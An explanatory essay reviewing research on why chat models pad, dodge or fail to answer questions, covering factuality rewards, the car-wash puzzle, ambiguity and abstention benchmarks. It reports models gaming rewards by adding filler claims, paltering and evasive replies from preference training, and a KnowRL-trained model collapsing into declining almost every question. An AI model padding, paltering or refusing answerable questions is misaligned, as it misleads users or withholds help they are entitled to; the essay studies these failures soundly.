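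The first term is close to factual precision, and the extra 1 avoids dividing by zero when a reply makes no claims. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the reply to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. *λ* and *μ* set the weights of detail and relevance. A reply in the wrong format gets −1.

Chen and colleagues call the third term a relevance reward, but the judge compares the two replies on overall quality as well as relevance. As in other such comparisons, a reply can win without answering the question.

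Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, was trained on about 4,000 questions written by another language model. It produced four replies to each question, and training made the replies with above-average rewards more likely. The training was repeated with different weights, and each version was tested on six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's.

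| What the reward included | *λ* | *μ* | Factual precision | Supported claims per reply | Unsupported claims per reply | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Truth and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Truth and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
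| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding truth alone made the replies much more accurate, but GPT-4o rated the starting model's replies better more often than not. Rewarding detail as well produced the most accurate replies and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general facts with little bearing on the question. Rewarding truth and relevance, without detail, raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision only 1.6 points lower than when rewarding truth alone.

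The last row shows how easily the reward can shift back toward favoring more claims. With *λ* at 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, nearly as much as the 0.1 for winning the comparison. With *λ* at 0.01, it adds only about 0.007.

The win rate is indirect evidence of whether replies answer the question, because GPT-4o judged how well each reply followed the instruction overall, and no people checked the results. The relevance reward also trains the model to win much the same comparison, although with a different judge, so the win rate was likely to improve.

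### Adding three filler claims

The first term encourages padding. For example, suppose a user asks what happened to last night's backups, and the model's reply makes five claims, three of them true. The model could add three more claims that are true but give the user no information about last night: a backup is a copy of data, disks can fail, and many offices run backups overnight. The table uses the weights from the best version above, with *λ* at 0 and *μ* at 0.1.

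| | Original reply | With three filler claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 3 of 5 | 6 of 8 |
| Factual precision | 60% | 75% |
| First term of the reward | 3/6 = 0.50 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Total reward if the judge prefers the reply | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Total reward if the judge does not | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The padded reply contains the same two errors as the original, but its precision is 15 points higher. Even when it loses the comparison, its reward (0.67) is higher than the original's reward for winning (0.60), so the relevance reward is too small to discourage padding.

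Padding raises the score less in longer replies. If 27 of 40 claims are true, three filler claims add only about 0.02, and the model would need 17 of them to make up for losing the comparison. But three extra sentences in a long reply may not change a judge's verdict, and then the model still gains by including them.

Padding raises the score of even an error-free reply. A reply with five true claims out of five scores 5/6, or 0.83, and one with eight out of eight scores 8/9, or 0.89. This probably helps explain why rewarding truth alone increased the number of supported claims in the experiment, although Chen and colleagues had warned that such a reward can make replies shorter.

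### An attempt to reproduce the result

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for making models more accurate, including Chen and colleagues' method. They first followed each method's original setup as closely as they could. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on the same four tests, two with short factual questions and two that call for long replies. They scored the long replies with VeriScore and had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request.

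None of the five methods fully reproduced its published results. On the shared tests, none gave a substantial improvement over the untrained model.

Filler claims were common. Among methods that wrote long replies, between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained at least one, or roughly two fifths. But most of these replies didn't contain many. We can work out the average by subtracting the relevant supported claims from all the supported ones:

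| Training method | Supported claims per biography | Filler claims among them | Supported claims per reply to general requests | Filler claims among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.9 | 18.2 | 3.7 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 1.3 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 10.1 | 1.1 | 17.6 | 4.4 |

The untrained model padded its replies about as much as the trained ones did. These results show that the training didn't remove the padding, but not that the training caused it.

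The true amount of filler is probably lower. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the claims that the language model had labelled relevant, but only 55% of those it had labelled irrelevant.

Amatya and colleagues also found that the reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. They left the relevance term out of their first run by mistake, and the model produced replies much like the one about Leon Wildes. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then described garden designers in general. This reply scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. The model openly stated that it couldn't answer, so the reply isn't a dodge, but the filler that followed raised the reward as though it were an answer.

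Training the model again with the relevance term included produced almost the same behavior. The judge preferred the trained model's reply only about a third of the time, so the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but the reproduction changed the model too little to show what the term does over a full training run, as Amatya and colleagues acknowledge. It used only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reproduced model's precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the original model's rose from 25.9% to 47.1%.

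The two papers also measured different things. A judge can prefer a reply as a whole even if it contains a few filler claims, so the relevance term could improve the win rate without removing them. I think this is the most likely explanation, because adding a filler claim to a long reply carries little risk. Testing it would require counting filler claims in replies from fully trained models with and without the relevance term, which neither paper does.

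Amatya and colleagues suggest investigating rewards that give credit only for claims that are both supported and relevant. This would remove the incentive to write about garden designers in general, but it would not be enough to make a model answer the question. For example, "The run started on time" is a supported claim about last night's backups, and a grader could easily label it relevant even though it doesn't answer the question.

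### Rewards that discourage answering

Some rewards have the opposite problem and teach a model to say too little. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 1 for openly declining to answer. (It also gives points for format and for accurate reasoning.) If a model has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns it 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, on average. That is more than 1 only when *p* is above two thirds, so a model with a 60% chance of being correct earns more on average by declining.

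In four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs, the model ended up declining to answer at least 96% of the training questions. A fifth run avoided this by using the published learning rate and training on examples first, so the points alone don't make the collapse inevitable.

The released KnowRL model also declined far more often after training. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, the share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy on the questions it tried to answer rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. Most of the refusals may have been justified, since the model was nearly always wrong when it did answer, but it had not become better at answering.

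FAITH, the fifth method, first trains the model on very short answers to factual questions. The model's average biography shrank from 274 words to three, which is too short to satisfy someone who asks for a biography, though it was slightly more accurate than the untrained model's biographies.

### A penalty for evasive answers

Developers can also penalise evasion directly. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hallucination Self-Play* while training a program to detect hallucinations, which are claims that a supplied text contradicts or doesn't support. One copy of a model, the generator, reads a question and some passages and writes a plausible but false answer. A second copy, the detector, tries to spot what is false. Training the two in turn gives the detector harder and harder examples.

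The detector judges each answer ten times. The generator's reward is the share of those judgments that miss the hallucination, or zero if all ten miss it. The generator soon learned to score well easily by giving correct answers, which the detector rarely flags because they contain nothing false.

Yang and colleagues therefore rewarded the generator only if its reply left out the correct answer or named something found in neither the question nor the passages. This stopped the generator from simply answering correctly, but not from avoiding the question. An evasive reply qualifies for the reward because it leaves out the correct answer, and it may contain nothing false for the detector to find.

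In one of their examples, the question is what year the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy died. An evasive reply identifies him as William Crookes, a prominent chemist active in the mid-19th century, which is true and on topic but doesn't give the year.

To catch such replies, they search for phrases typical of refusals and use a language model to judge whether the reply is evasive. Their instructions define an evasive reply as one that doesn't directly give what the question asks for and instead offers vague descriptions, restatements or partial information. The model is told to ignore accuracy, so "Crookes died in 1905" is not evasive, although the year is wrong. The generator gets −1 for any evasive reply or refusal.

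Yang and colleagues tested the generator on 500 questions with and without these safeguards:

| Version | Replies that earned a reward | Average reward | Rewarded replies that were really false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 91 | 0.288 | 90% |
| No penalty for evasion | 277 | 0.333 | 70% |
| Penalty, but no check for the correct answer or new names | 500 | 1.000 | 0% |

Without the penalty, three times as many replies earned a reward, which suggests the generator had often been evasive. But the percentages in the last column come from reading only ten replies for each version, so 90% and 70% differ by just two replies. The table also doesn't show how many replies were evasive. The average reward of 1.000 is puzzling, because with ten attempts the formula allows at most 0.9.

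The instructions could be useful for chat models because they separate answering from being correct, which many graders fail to do. The penalty would need changes, because a response with a wrong year scores better than one with no year. That suits a program meant to write false answers, but it would encourage a chat model to guess. Developers would have to add a larger penalty for false answers and exempt honest admissions such as "I can't see the logs", and perhaps partial answers that are labeled as partial.

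### Training on human preferences

Many chat models also learn from people's preferences between replies, and people may prefer a reply that misleads them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether this training makes models more likely to produce statements without regard to whether they are true. They took the term "bullshit" for such statements from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

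The Bullshit Index compares the probability a model assigns to a claim (its belief) with whether it makes that claim to the user. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the two. A model scores 0 if it always asserts what it believes or always asserts the opposite, because in both cases its assertions depend on its beliefs. It scores 1 if its assertions are uncorrelated with its beliefs.

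The researchers also sorted misleading replies into four kinds: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering. One of their tests has 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. They found that training on human feedback made the models more indifferent to truth by these measures, and that asking a model to reason before replying increased empty rhetoric and paltering.

The index alone can't detect paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. If a model's input shows that both backups failed, but its reply mentions only that the run started on time, the reply matches the model's belief and doesn't raise the index, however misleading it is. Evidence about paltering therefore depends on graders' labels, and graders have to judge what the user would infer from the reply as well as whether it is true.

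Paltering and dodging also overlap only partly. If a salesperson is asked whether a phone is waterproof and replies "It has excellent reviews", they are dodging, and probably paltering too. If they are asked for the phone's best feature and truthfully name its camera, but hide a battery fault, they have answered the question and may still be paltering. So although an increase in paltering is a reason to worry about training on human preferences, it doesn't measure how much more often the trained models leave questions unanswered.

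## When do current chat models answer the wrong question?

Chat models also miss questions that nobody would have a reason to avoid. In the best-documented example, a user writes, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 100 meters away," and then asks, "Should I walk or drive?" Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

"Walk" completely answers the question as the user worded it because it picks one of the two options. It is wrong because walking doesn't serve the user's domain goal, a clean car. But what someone should do always depends on a goal, and "walk" would be good advice for a short trip on one's own. The mistake can therefore be described either as answering a question about short trips or as understanding the user's question but missing a fact needed to answer it.

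### How many models say "walk"?

The question, with the distance given as 50 metres, spread on social media in February 2026 after four chat assistants all recommended walking. That month, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* made each model choose between walking and driving and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose driving. Over ten more tries each, five models always chose driving, 15 sometimes did and 33 never did. People make the mistake too, since only 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same choice chose driving.

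Some of the right choices were luck. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first try, arguing that walking pollutes more because it burns calories and producing food takes energy. On the next ten tries it gave the same argument but chose walking every time.

Later models still disagreed in polls run by Wunderlich's company, Opper. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. In *I want to wash my car*, a poll of four models, GPT-5.5 chose walking and Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving. One answer per model is weak evidence, since GPT-5 chose driving on only seven of its ten tries in Wunderlich's test. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

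### Changing the distance and the goal

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the distance and the goal each affect the choice between walking and driving. The study used seven downloadable models, which let the researchers read the probability of "walk" and "drive" as the model's final answer. The score is log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive), so a positive score favours walking. A score of 2.3 means that "walk" is ten times as likely as "drive".

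They wrote six phrasings of each of three questions, about washing a car 100 metres away, filling its tank 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. Six of the seven models preferred walking on all six car wash phrasings. Across the three questions, those six models got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of its 18 right. (Li and colleagues count driving as correct for the flat tyre too, which is debatable, since driving on a flat tyre can damage the wheel.)

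They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that used the fact that the car has to be at the car wash would prefer driving there at every distance. A model that ignored the goal would give the same scores for the car wash as for coffee. The models did neither, as these five show:

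| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m away | Score for car wash, 10 m away | Shortest distance at which it drove for coffee | Shortest distance at which it drove to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

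In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. The car wash lowered the score by a roughly constant amount. For Qwen3-32B, the drop averaged 2.9, which divides the odds of walking by about 18. But the model favoured walking so strongly over short distances that it still preferred to walk to a car wash a kilometre away, even though the goal should have settled the choice.

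GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right because it had little preference for walking, even to get coffee 10 metres away. Its score still fell as distance increased, as the other models' scores did.

These scores measure a model's preference before it writes anything, and its written reply can differ. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving on only one of ten tries. The coffee prompts don't mention a car, so the lower scores for the car wash may partly reflect an association between the words "car" and "drive". A better comparison would keep the car wash and change the errand.

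### Stating the goal first

A simple remedy is to make the model say what the user wants before it answers. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking the question 20 times with each set of instructions:

| Instructions | Times it recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The same, with facts about the user, her car and where it is parked | 6 |
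| Act as an expert adviser, and state the situation, task, action and result in that order | 17 |
| The same, with the facts about the user | 19 |

How the model worded the task seems to have determined its answer. In the 17 successes without the extra facts, the model stated the task in terms of the car, as in "Get your car to the car wash". In the three failures, it stated the task in terms of the person.

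The same instructions worked much less well inside a long system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before the user types anything. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 trials with the short instructions alone. With the instructions inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

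Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply from a separate informal test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also had the model play a job candidate and keep most answers under 60 words, and either could have hurt accuracy. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so we can't tell how much of its perfect score came from stating the task.

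### Altered puzzles

Driving was the right answer every time in Jo's experiments, so an instruction that made a model recommend driving everywhere would have scored 100%. A model can learn the usual answer to a well-known puzzle and then give it even when someone changes the puzzle. For example, if the user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is sensible, and a model that says "drive" is answering the familiar version.

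Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of prompts to test for this kind of error, though most have nothing to do with famous puzzles. One prompt in each pair has an unstated requirement, and a small edit removes it from the other. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" means that the object is no longer too heavy to carry. They kept a pair only if at least four of five people agreed on the right choice for each version. Ten models then answered each prompt seven times. The table shows how often four of them chose the more demanding option, such as driving:

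| | When the requirement applied | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, so an ordinary test using only the versions with the requirement would have ranked it first, but it came fourth when the versions without it also counted. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings were also used to choose which pairs to keep.

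Memory of the car wash puzzle is probably not the main cause. If it were, we would expect more of these errors on pairs of the same type, where something has to be at the destination, but the models made about as many on the other types. A general preference for the safer option fits this result better. The models did miss requirements of the car wash type more often, though. When the requirement applied, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other type. For example, when a user asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model said "drive" only 46% of the time.

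Tests on the pairs also cast doubt on whether instructions fix the problem. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly helped a model tell the two versions apart, and only by about four percentage points. Breaking the goal into steps is the closest to Jo's method, and it didn't help GPT-OSS-120B, which had plenty of room to improve. Some of Jo's gain could therefore come from a greater tendency to recommend driving.

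A grader can make the same mistake as the models. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the requirement from the original prompt, it marked 95 of 96 correct replies to the altered prompts as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it graded all 96 correctly.

### The wrong question, or a missing fact?

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) works backwards from the user's goal to find the fact that a "walk" reply misses. The car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. It is now with its owner, so any plan that works must move the car. A model could know exactly what the user wants and still get one of these steps wrong.

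In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. The reply seems to account for the goal and the need to take the car through the wash, but it gets the car's location wrong.

The 17 successes in Jo's results fit either explanation. Stating the task helped far more than adding facts, which seems to support the explanation that the model takes up the wrong question. But the task statement, "Get your car to the car wash", did more than restate the user's goal. It included the requirement that the car be at the car wash, while the added facts were only about where the car was parked.

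Li and colleagues ran a better test by adding the missing requirement to the prompt without giving away the answer, for instance by saying that the couch was far too heavy to carry. For comparison, they added an irrelevant clause of similar length about the colour of its cover. The requirement raised the share of correct choices by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. These models had been missing the requirement in 20%, 13% and 10% of their tries, so supplying it removed most of the errors. We would expect this if the models had understood the question but lacked a fact. The result isn't conclusive, because mentioning the couch's weight might also make a model reconsider what the user is trying to do.

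Neither explanation covers replies that mention the missing fact and then ignore it. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", but still chose walking. Jo found a similar contradiction in about a tenth of the failures.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found many more such replies. They attribute these to salience bias, a tendency to focus on prominent details such as distances and prices and overlook what the task requires. Their benchmark has 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with added numbers that invite a calculation. A good reply points out the problem and doesn't offer a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap on 54.8% of the requests, and eight models avoided it on fewer than 30%. The requests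 were selected because they had fooled a strong model, so the results don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

GLM-5.1 recognised a trap and complied anyway in 44% of its replies. Wu and colleagues report that this model complied 86% of the time after recognising a trap, but their calculation leaves out the replies in which it recognised the trap and refused. Including those lowers the figure to about 60%, compared with about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

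Wu and colleagues then took replies of this kind from four models and asked the models about the relevant fact without the misleading task. More than 90% of the new replies were right. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the task suppresses it. This is convincing for replies that mentioned the problem, but it doesn't show what happened when a model never mentioned it, which is the more common failure on the car wash question.

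On balance, the evidence favours the view that models miss a fact over the view that they answer the wrong question, as long as "missing" a fact includes knowing it but not using it. A cleaner experiment would add one of two sentences to the car wash question. "All I care about is having a clean car" states the goal without the requirement, and "The car has to be in the wash bay" states the requirement. If the first sentence alone changed the answer, that would suggest the models had been answering a question about short trips. The gift card version would show whether either sentence just made them say "drive" more often.

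### Losing the question over many turns

In a long conversation, a model has to work out which question is current. It often needs earlier turns to do this, as when the user asks "And B?", but those turns can also distract it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, write the next reply in real conversations between users and chat models, given either the whole conversation or a shortened version. GPT-5 then judged which reply addressed the user's current message more clearly and accurately.

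When given the full conversation history, the models sometimes repeated material from earlier replies instead of addressing the latest message. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary made new replies about 25% shorter at the median, and often better. Removing the whole history made new replies much worse, which is unsurprising since only about 36% of the later user messages made sense on their own.

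In one conversation, the user asked for code using UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and three turns later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming another method. The model correctly identified the new request and switched methods, but it kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Huang and colleagues' quality ratings cover errors like this as well as replies that miss the current message altogether, so they don't measure how often a model answers the wrong question.

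A model can also start answering before the user has finished asking. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Laban and colleagues, who split maths problems into pieces and revealed them over several turns. All 15 models did worse this way than with the whole problem at once, mainly because they guessed the missing details and tried to solve the problem too early. Such a reply may correctly answer the guessed problem but not the user's. Asking for the missing details would often have been better.

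### Details that don't help the asker

A reply can also answer the right question and then add more, and some additions are welcome. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023), people imagined working in a café that had iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay but no iced tea. When a customer asked, "Do you have iced tea?", a plain "No" would have been a complete answer, but most people also offered an alternative. They usually suggested iced coffee, the closest option to what the customer wanted, and rarely mentioned the Chardonnay.

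A second experiment tested whether people considered the asker's goal or just chose the most similar item. It kept the available options the same but changed the reason for asking, and people changed what they offered to suit the reason. Only 3% of their replies listed every option, and 8% offered nothing beyond the "no".

GPT-3 listed every option in 42% of its replies and never gave a plain "no". One worked example that explained why the chosen option was relevant reduced that share to 9%. An example without the explanation reduced it to zero, so the model may have copied the form of a short reply without inferring what the customer needed.

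GPT-3 is long out of date, and the evidence about newer models is less direct. The shorter replies in Huang and colleagues' study suggest that replies in long conversations are long partly because they repeat old material. Filler claims were common in the biographies that Amatya and colleagues examined, even before training for accuracy.

Models can also pad their replies with questions. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), people compared replies by professional writers with replies by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. In one conversation about buying a vehicle, the writer mentions a popular truck and asks whether the customer has test-driven one. The model remarks that trucks are good for towing, then asks at least six numbered questions about passengers, fuel, budget and so on. One annotator judged that this was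 not a reasonable way to continue, though that is one opinion about one reply. Each question could help someone choose a truck, but a customer in a shop would probably leave if an assistant asked them all at once.

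## When is it right for a chat model not to answer?

Some questions have no answer that a chat model can give, and others have answers it should not give. The best reply is then often an open non-answer, such as an admission of ignorance, a request for clarification or a refusal. There are five such cases, and each calls for a different reply. These examples come from the office with the two backups:

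| Case | Question | A cooperative reply | Does the question stay open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not know | "Which backups completed?" | "I can't see the logs. If you paste them here, I'll check." | Yes, until someone looks |
| The question is ambiguous | "Did the backup complete?" | "Do you mean A or B?" | Yes, while the user explains |
| The question assumes something false | "Why did B fail?" | "B didn't fail. It finished at four." | No, there is nothing left to explain |
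| No answer exists | "Which disk will fail first?" | "Nobody can know, but the older one is more likely to." | No, though a question about the odds can replace it |
| Answering would do harm | "What is the administrator's password?" | "I won't give out passwords. The office manager can reset yours." | For the user, yes |

Not knowing an answer is easy to confuse with there being none. Roberts's rules let participants drop a question once they find that they can't answer it. A model that replies "I can't see the logs" is saying only that it lacks the answer itself, and the user can still open them. If the model replied "There's no way to tell", a user who believed it would drop a question they could answer in a minute by opening the logs.

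A model can sometimes answer an ambiguous question without asking for clarification. If the user could be asking about either A or B, and the model knows that A completed and B did not, it can say so. Asking makes more sense when there are too many readings to cover, or when a wrong guess would do serious damage, such as when the user is about to wipe a disk.

### Is "I don't know" relevant?

Theorists disagree about how to classify these replies. Agha and Warstadt give three natural responses to "Who is Betsy bringing to the wedding?": "I don't know", "Why does it matter?" and "Who's Betsy?" Following Roberts, they count all three as irrelevant because none helps resolve the question. They normally expect irrelevant replies to sound wrong, so they have to treat these natural-sounding ones as exceptions.

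The thesis *Discourse-level information structure and the challenge of metadiscursives* treats replies like "I don't know" and "Who's Betsy?" as evidence against Roberts's account. If a reply has to answer the question under discussion to be acceptable, the account wrongly predicts that "I don't know" is unacceptable. Roberts's definition may fit "Who's Betsy?" better, since it allows questions that are part of a strategy for answering, and someone who has never heard of Betsy may need to ask who she is before answering.

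Ginzburg (2018) starts from the replies that people find acceptable and describes relevance as the relation between such a reply and the question. The theory therefore has to account for every acceptable reply, including "I don't know". *Characterizing the Response Space of Questions* (Ginzburg, Yusupujiang and colleagues, 2019) treats a clarification request as raising a new question about what the speaker meant, such as who "Betsy" refers to. The hearer can return to the original question once the new one is settled.

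The two sides disagree less than their use of "relevant" suggests. Ginzburg has a separate test for whether a reply is about the question. Suppose someone asks Jill when the train is leaving. We can truthfully report that she provided information about when it is leaving if she replies "At 2:58", but not if she replies "I haven't got a clue". So both sides agree that "I don't know" is a natural reply and that it leaves the question open. A chat model's reply of "I can't see the logs" is likewise reasonable but doesn't settle the question, so it would be best for graders to record separately whether a reply is reasonable and whether it settles the question.

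People use open non-answers fairly often. Ginzburg and colleagues classified 506 responses to questions in the British National Corpus, mostly from everyday conversation. About 61% were direct answers, 8% were indirect answers, 8% were clarification requests, and 4% were admissions of not knowing. In a smaller set of Polish conversations, 10% of responses were admissions of not knowing. Ginzburg and colleagues class these admissions as "evasion", along with changing the topic, but count the two separately. The rate of clarification requests is a poor target for chat models because it includes people saying "What?" when they misheard.

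### Do models know when to hold back?

The broadest test, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), put more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets to 20 models. It covers six situations in which a model should not give a definite answer: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the matter is subjective, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear.

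One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A model can ask for the weight, or explain that the dose in milligrams is five times the dog's weight in kilograms. Like "If it rains" in the picnic example, the second reply turns the owner's question into one the owner can answer, in this case by weighing the dog.

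Kirichenko and colleagues made similar questions in mathematics and science by taking standard test problems and deleting everything before the final question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained. A model that never answered would have perfect recall, so the researchers also checked how often models abstained unnecessarily, which was generally rare.

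Results varied widely between datasets, from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near-zero recall on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented details missing from the question, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Longer reasoning made one of them more accurate on answerable questions, but no better at abstaining and sometimes worse.

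Two pairs of models is a small sample, but another comparison supports the same conclusion. Tülu's developers released copies of this open model from successive stages of its training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, which used example replies and human preferences, and dropped after the third, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite answers teaches a model to give them even when it shouldn't. That seems likely, since a model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for saying that a problem can't be solved.

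A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The definition of abstention also covers any reply that "refrains from directly answering", so a judge who read this literally could give credit for a dodge such as "The run started on time".

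### Noticing ambiguity without asking

A model may fail to ask for clarification because it doesn't detect the ambiguity, or because it detects it and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these two causes. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had marked ambiguous questions and listed their readings. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

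Ten models first answered the questions and then, in a separate task, classified each one as ambiguous or not. Most models correctly identified a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%. But when answering, no model requested clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages improved their answers and made them request clarification even less often.

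The gap is large, but two features of the experiment exaggerate it. First, many models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones without understanding any of them. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. Second, Su and Cardie asked the models to answer directly in the answering task, so a direct answer may only reflect that instruction.

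The study labeled replies as refusals, answers or clarifying questions, so a model that named the actress in each of the three films would count as answering. That reply is better than a clarifying question, because the user gets the answer without another turn. A model that names one actress without saying which film it means has silently chosen one reading of the question, and the user may never find out. These silent choices are the real problem, and to measure it we would need to count them and test newer models, because the most recent one in the study was GPT-4.1.

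### Questions that assume something false

Speakers routinely slip new information into questions, and listeners accept it. Roberts gives the example of a gossip who asks, "Isn't it shocking that Mary has run away from home?" A listener who discusses how shocking it is has accepted that Mary ran away. Similarly, a model that responds to "Why did B fail?" with a list of common causes has accepted that B failed. If B did not fail, the user comes away more confident of something false, even though each item on the list may be true.

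When a question rests on a false assumption, a good reply corrects it and then addresses whatever led the user to ask. For example, if a user asks why B failed when it didn't, the model could reply, "B didn't fail. The warning you saw was about disk space."

AbstentionBench includes several sets of questions with false premises, and Kirichenko and colleagues list false premises among the situations that models persistently found hard. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, beat the ordinary GPT-4o on two of the sets, so reasoning may help more with false premises than with missing details. More recently, Wu and colleagues gave models impossible requests, and some models pointed out the problem but complied anyway, so, as with ambiguity, a model can notice a problem without acting on it.

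A model can also be wrong to reject a question's premise. If a user asks why a company's chief executive resigned last week, a model whose training ended months ago may only have information that she is still in the job. It should look this up if it can. Otherwise, replying "I have no record of her resigning, but it may have happened after my training" is better than denying that she resigned or inventing a reason.

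### How scoring rewards guessing

Test scores affect how developers train their models, and most tests treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models keep making things up. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong.

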